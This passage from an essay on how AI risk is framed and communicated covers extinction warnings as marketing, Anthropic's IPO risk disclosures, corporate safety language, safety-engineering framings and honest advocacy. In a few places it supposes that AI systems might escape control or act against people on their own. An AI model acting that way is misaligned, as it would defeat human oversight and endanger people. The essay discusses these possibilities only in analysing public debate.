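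According to Faisal, Bessent said the understanding had nothing to do with competition. But competition is the main reason to expect either side to break it, because armed forces that wait for human approval may act more slowly than those that don't. A precise promise would at least make a breach visible, but under this one each country could gradually remove people from its decisions and still say it had kept its word.

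### Dangers that suit a company

Critics accuse AI companies of choosing their framing for profit, and some say that warnings of extinction advertise the product. Messer (2026) writes in *The death of humanity*, "Everyone selling you that story is selling you something." Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, argues more carefully that if customers hear AI could wipe out civilisation, they will assume it can handle their email. Serazio, who studies media at Boston College, accepts that the risks can be real and thinks the warnings help to sell AI whether or not anyone intends them to.

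Investors seem untroubled by warnings about AI risk. Peck (2026), in *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries*, calls the prospect of an AI apocalypse "surprisingly bullish". Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, reports that the company's prospectus contained some of the most extreme risk factors in the history of IPOs. Anthropic nevertheless sold 980 million shares at $83 each, raising $81.3 billion, and the price closed 17 percent higher on the first day of trading, 19 November.

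These figures come from DMNews' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026), which also explains that the warning was included because securities law requires a company to tell buyers what could go wrong. The warning is therefore poor evidence of a marketing decision. The sale shows that the warning didn't frighten investors away, but they may have bought the shares for Anthropic's growth and paid little attention to the risks.

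Serazio's own research also counts against the stronger form of the charge. Serazio studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found themes such as efficiency and empowerment. Companies have advertised AI that organises a book club or helps a child write a fan letter. Their paid advertising seems to promote convenience rather than warn of extinction.

Another reply is that the warnings are older than the products. Bregman (2026), in *Yes, you should panic about AI*, argues that a small group of experts has been making alarming claims about AI for ten years and that events have proved them right. MIRI, a nonprofit research institute with no AI product to sell, dates back even further, to 2000. This history is a strong answer to the claim that companies invented the danger, but it is weaker evidence that AI will cause a catastrophe, because someone can be right about how fast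 AI improves and wrong about whether it will escape control.

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic, wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that "This is not a marketing stunt." Serazio replies that a warning can be sincere and still good for sales. That is right, but the charge of marketing is then only about the warning's effects, which give nobody a reason to disbelieve it.

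The other version of the charge, that companies describe safety in ways that suit the rules they prefer, has better support. De, Lima and Zou (2026), in *What is Safety?*, analysed 75 documents from the websites of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the top 25 relevant search results for each company. The documents spread responsibility for safety among developers, users and governments but were vague about who would answer for actual harm. Anthropic wanted regulation to be "as surgical as possible", and Google recommended caution about changing the law on liability. Google's recommendation is significant because liability is one of the main ways to remove a careless developer's advantage. The companies also compared their work to nuclear power and aviation, two industries in which outside regulators can shut down an unsafe operation.

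De and colleagues can show what the companies emphasised but not why. A company that sincerely expected heavy regulation to backfire would write much the same thing, and Amodei gives that reason for wanting "surgical" rules. The study also had no comparison group. If universities and charities wrote about safety in the same vague way, the companies' commercial interests would be a less likely explanation.

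A company's request for regulation doesn't settle the matter either. A law that slows every developer may burden the leaders least, which is why the Trump administration could dismiss their request for an antitrust exemption as "moat-digging". Whether a company supports a rule that would burden it more than its rivals would be more informative. Strict liability for break-ins by a developer's own agents would be such a rule for OpenAI after the Medicare breach.

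### Extinction and ordinary safety engineering

Talk of extinction could also do harm when the speaker has nothing to sell. Albergotti (2026), in *We have nothing to fear but AI fear itself*, worries that people who blindly believe such warnings will miss real risks to the economy and society. Kasirzadeh (2025), in *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, argues that when politicians and newspapers treat AI safety as mainly about extinction, they sideline the safety engineers who are already fixing today's unreliable systems. The public may conclude that safeguards matter only in extreme situations, and practical lawmakers may dismiss the subject as science fiction.

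Kasirzadeh and Balint Gyevnar reviewed 383 peer-reviewed papers on AI safety published up to November 2023. Very few dealt explicitly with extinction, while roughly two-thirds proposed or tested practical ways to reduce a risk. These findings support the claim that extinction is a poor summary of the field. But they fit poorly with the claim that extinction crowds out engineering, since the engineering papers greatly outnumbered the others and the number of safety papers had been rising since 2016. The review probably understates the work on extinction, because much of it appears on company websites and forums without peer review. A count of papers would also miss any crowding out in parliaments or funding decisions. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, however, give some reason to doubt that the public can worry about only one risk at a time.

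Kasirzadeh instead proposes presenting AI safety as the newest branch of safety engineering, alongside aviation safety and drug safety. With this framing, lawmakers could regulate failures they can observe without first deciding whether superintelligence is possible. Specialists in software security and human-computer interaction would see a place for their expertise. People who disagree about the probability of extinction could still support requiring self-driving cars to obey speed limits.

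The remedies also overlap well with those proposed by people who fear a takeover. They include a confidential database of near misses, modelled on the one in aviation, and public investment in tools for interpreting AI systems and monitoring them after release. An audience persuaded by this framing would therefore support much more of the work favoured under the goal-and-power and loss-of-control framings than an audience persuaded by fears about jobs would.

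One objection is that fixes for today's systems won't work on superintelligent ones. Kasirzadeh answers that safety engineering has always been incremental, and that early aircraft inspections grew into today's strict rules through decades of learning from failures. But aviation had that time, and no single crash could have ended it. Someone who expects superintelligence within five years will doubt that AI safety has decades to learn or that every failure will be survivable. For that person, a framing built on gradual learning leaves out the main problem.

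### Whether the audience would mind knowing why

Any short message about AI leaves out most of what is true, so omission alone can't be dishonest. To check whether a true message has a misleading emphasis, a speaker can ask whether the audience would object if they knew the reason for it.

The campaigner who talks to parents about children might honestly explain, "I talked about children because you care about them, and this law would protect them." Few parents would mind. But if the honest explanation is, "I talked about children because you would have opposed the law if you had known it was mostly about something else," the framing works only while parents don't know the reason for it. Many would feel cheated if they found out, even if everything the campaigner said about children was accurate.

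The software framing can pass this test. A researcher could say that AI models are poorly understood software and should be audited for that reason, whatever else one believes about them. The plan to introduce the argument in stages is more doubtful. A commenter on *Reframing the AI Risk* predicted that machine-learning researchers who recognized the plan would accuse safety advocates of "getting sneaky and using euphemisms". Teachers also begin with the easy part, but a good teacher will answer questions about the hard part. An advocate who talks about bugs should be equally willing to say, if asked, that AI systems might one day act against people on their own.

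Amodei handles tone well because he explains his choice of tone in the essay. Readers also know that he runs a company that "surgical" rules would bind, so they can take that into account.

If the British institute kept all its work and changed only its name, people who wanted less safety work could complain. If it quietly dropped research on bias, people harmed by biased systems would complain. Officials could tell both groups what had changed, even though they couldn't please both.

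The American and Chinese negotiators presumably knew that "human control" was vague, so neither side was misleading the other. But members of the public who hear that people will stay in charge of military AI may think the matter is settled, and could fairly object on learning that nobody had defined how people would be involved.

The test has weaknesses. Some people resent any attempt by a group they dislike to influence them, so their objection shows little about the message. Others will forgive a trick because they like the result. It helps to ask more narrowly whether knowing the reason would have given the audience good grounds to decide differently. Even then, speakers are judging their own conduct and have an interest in approving it.

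A speaker who states their own reason for supporting a policy doesn't have to guess how listeners would react to it. A campaigner could tell a union meeting, "I worry most about losing control of these systems. You may worry more about your jobs. This law would help with both, and here is how." Some listeners may leave, and if so many leave that the campaign would fail, it was relying on them not knowing the campaigner's main concern.
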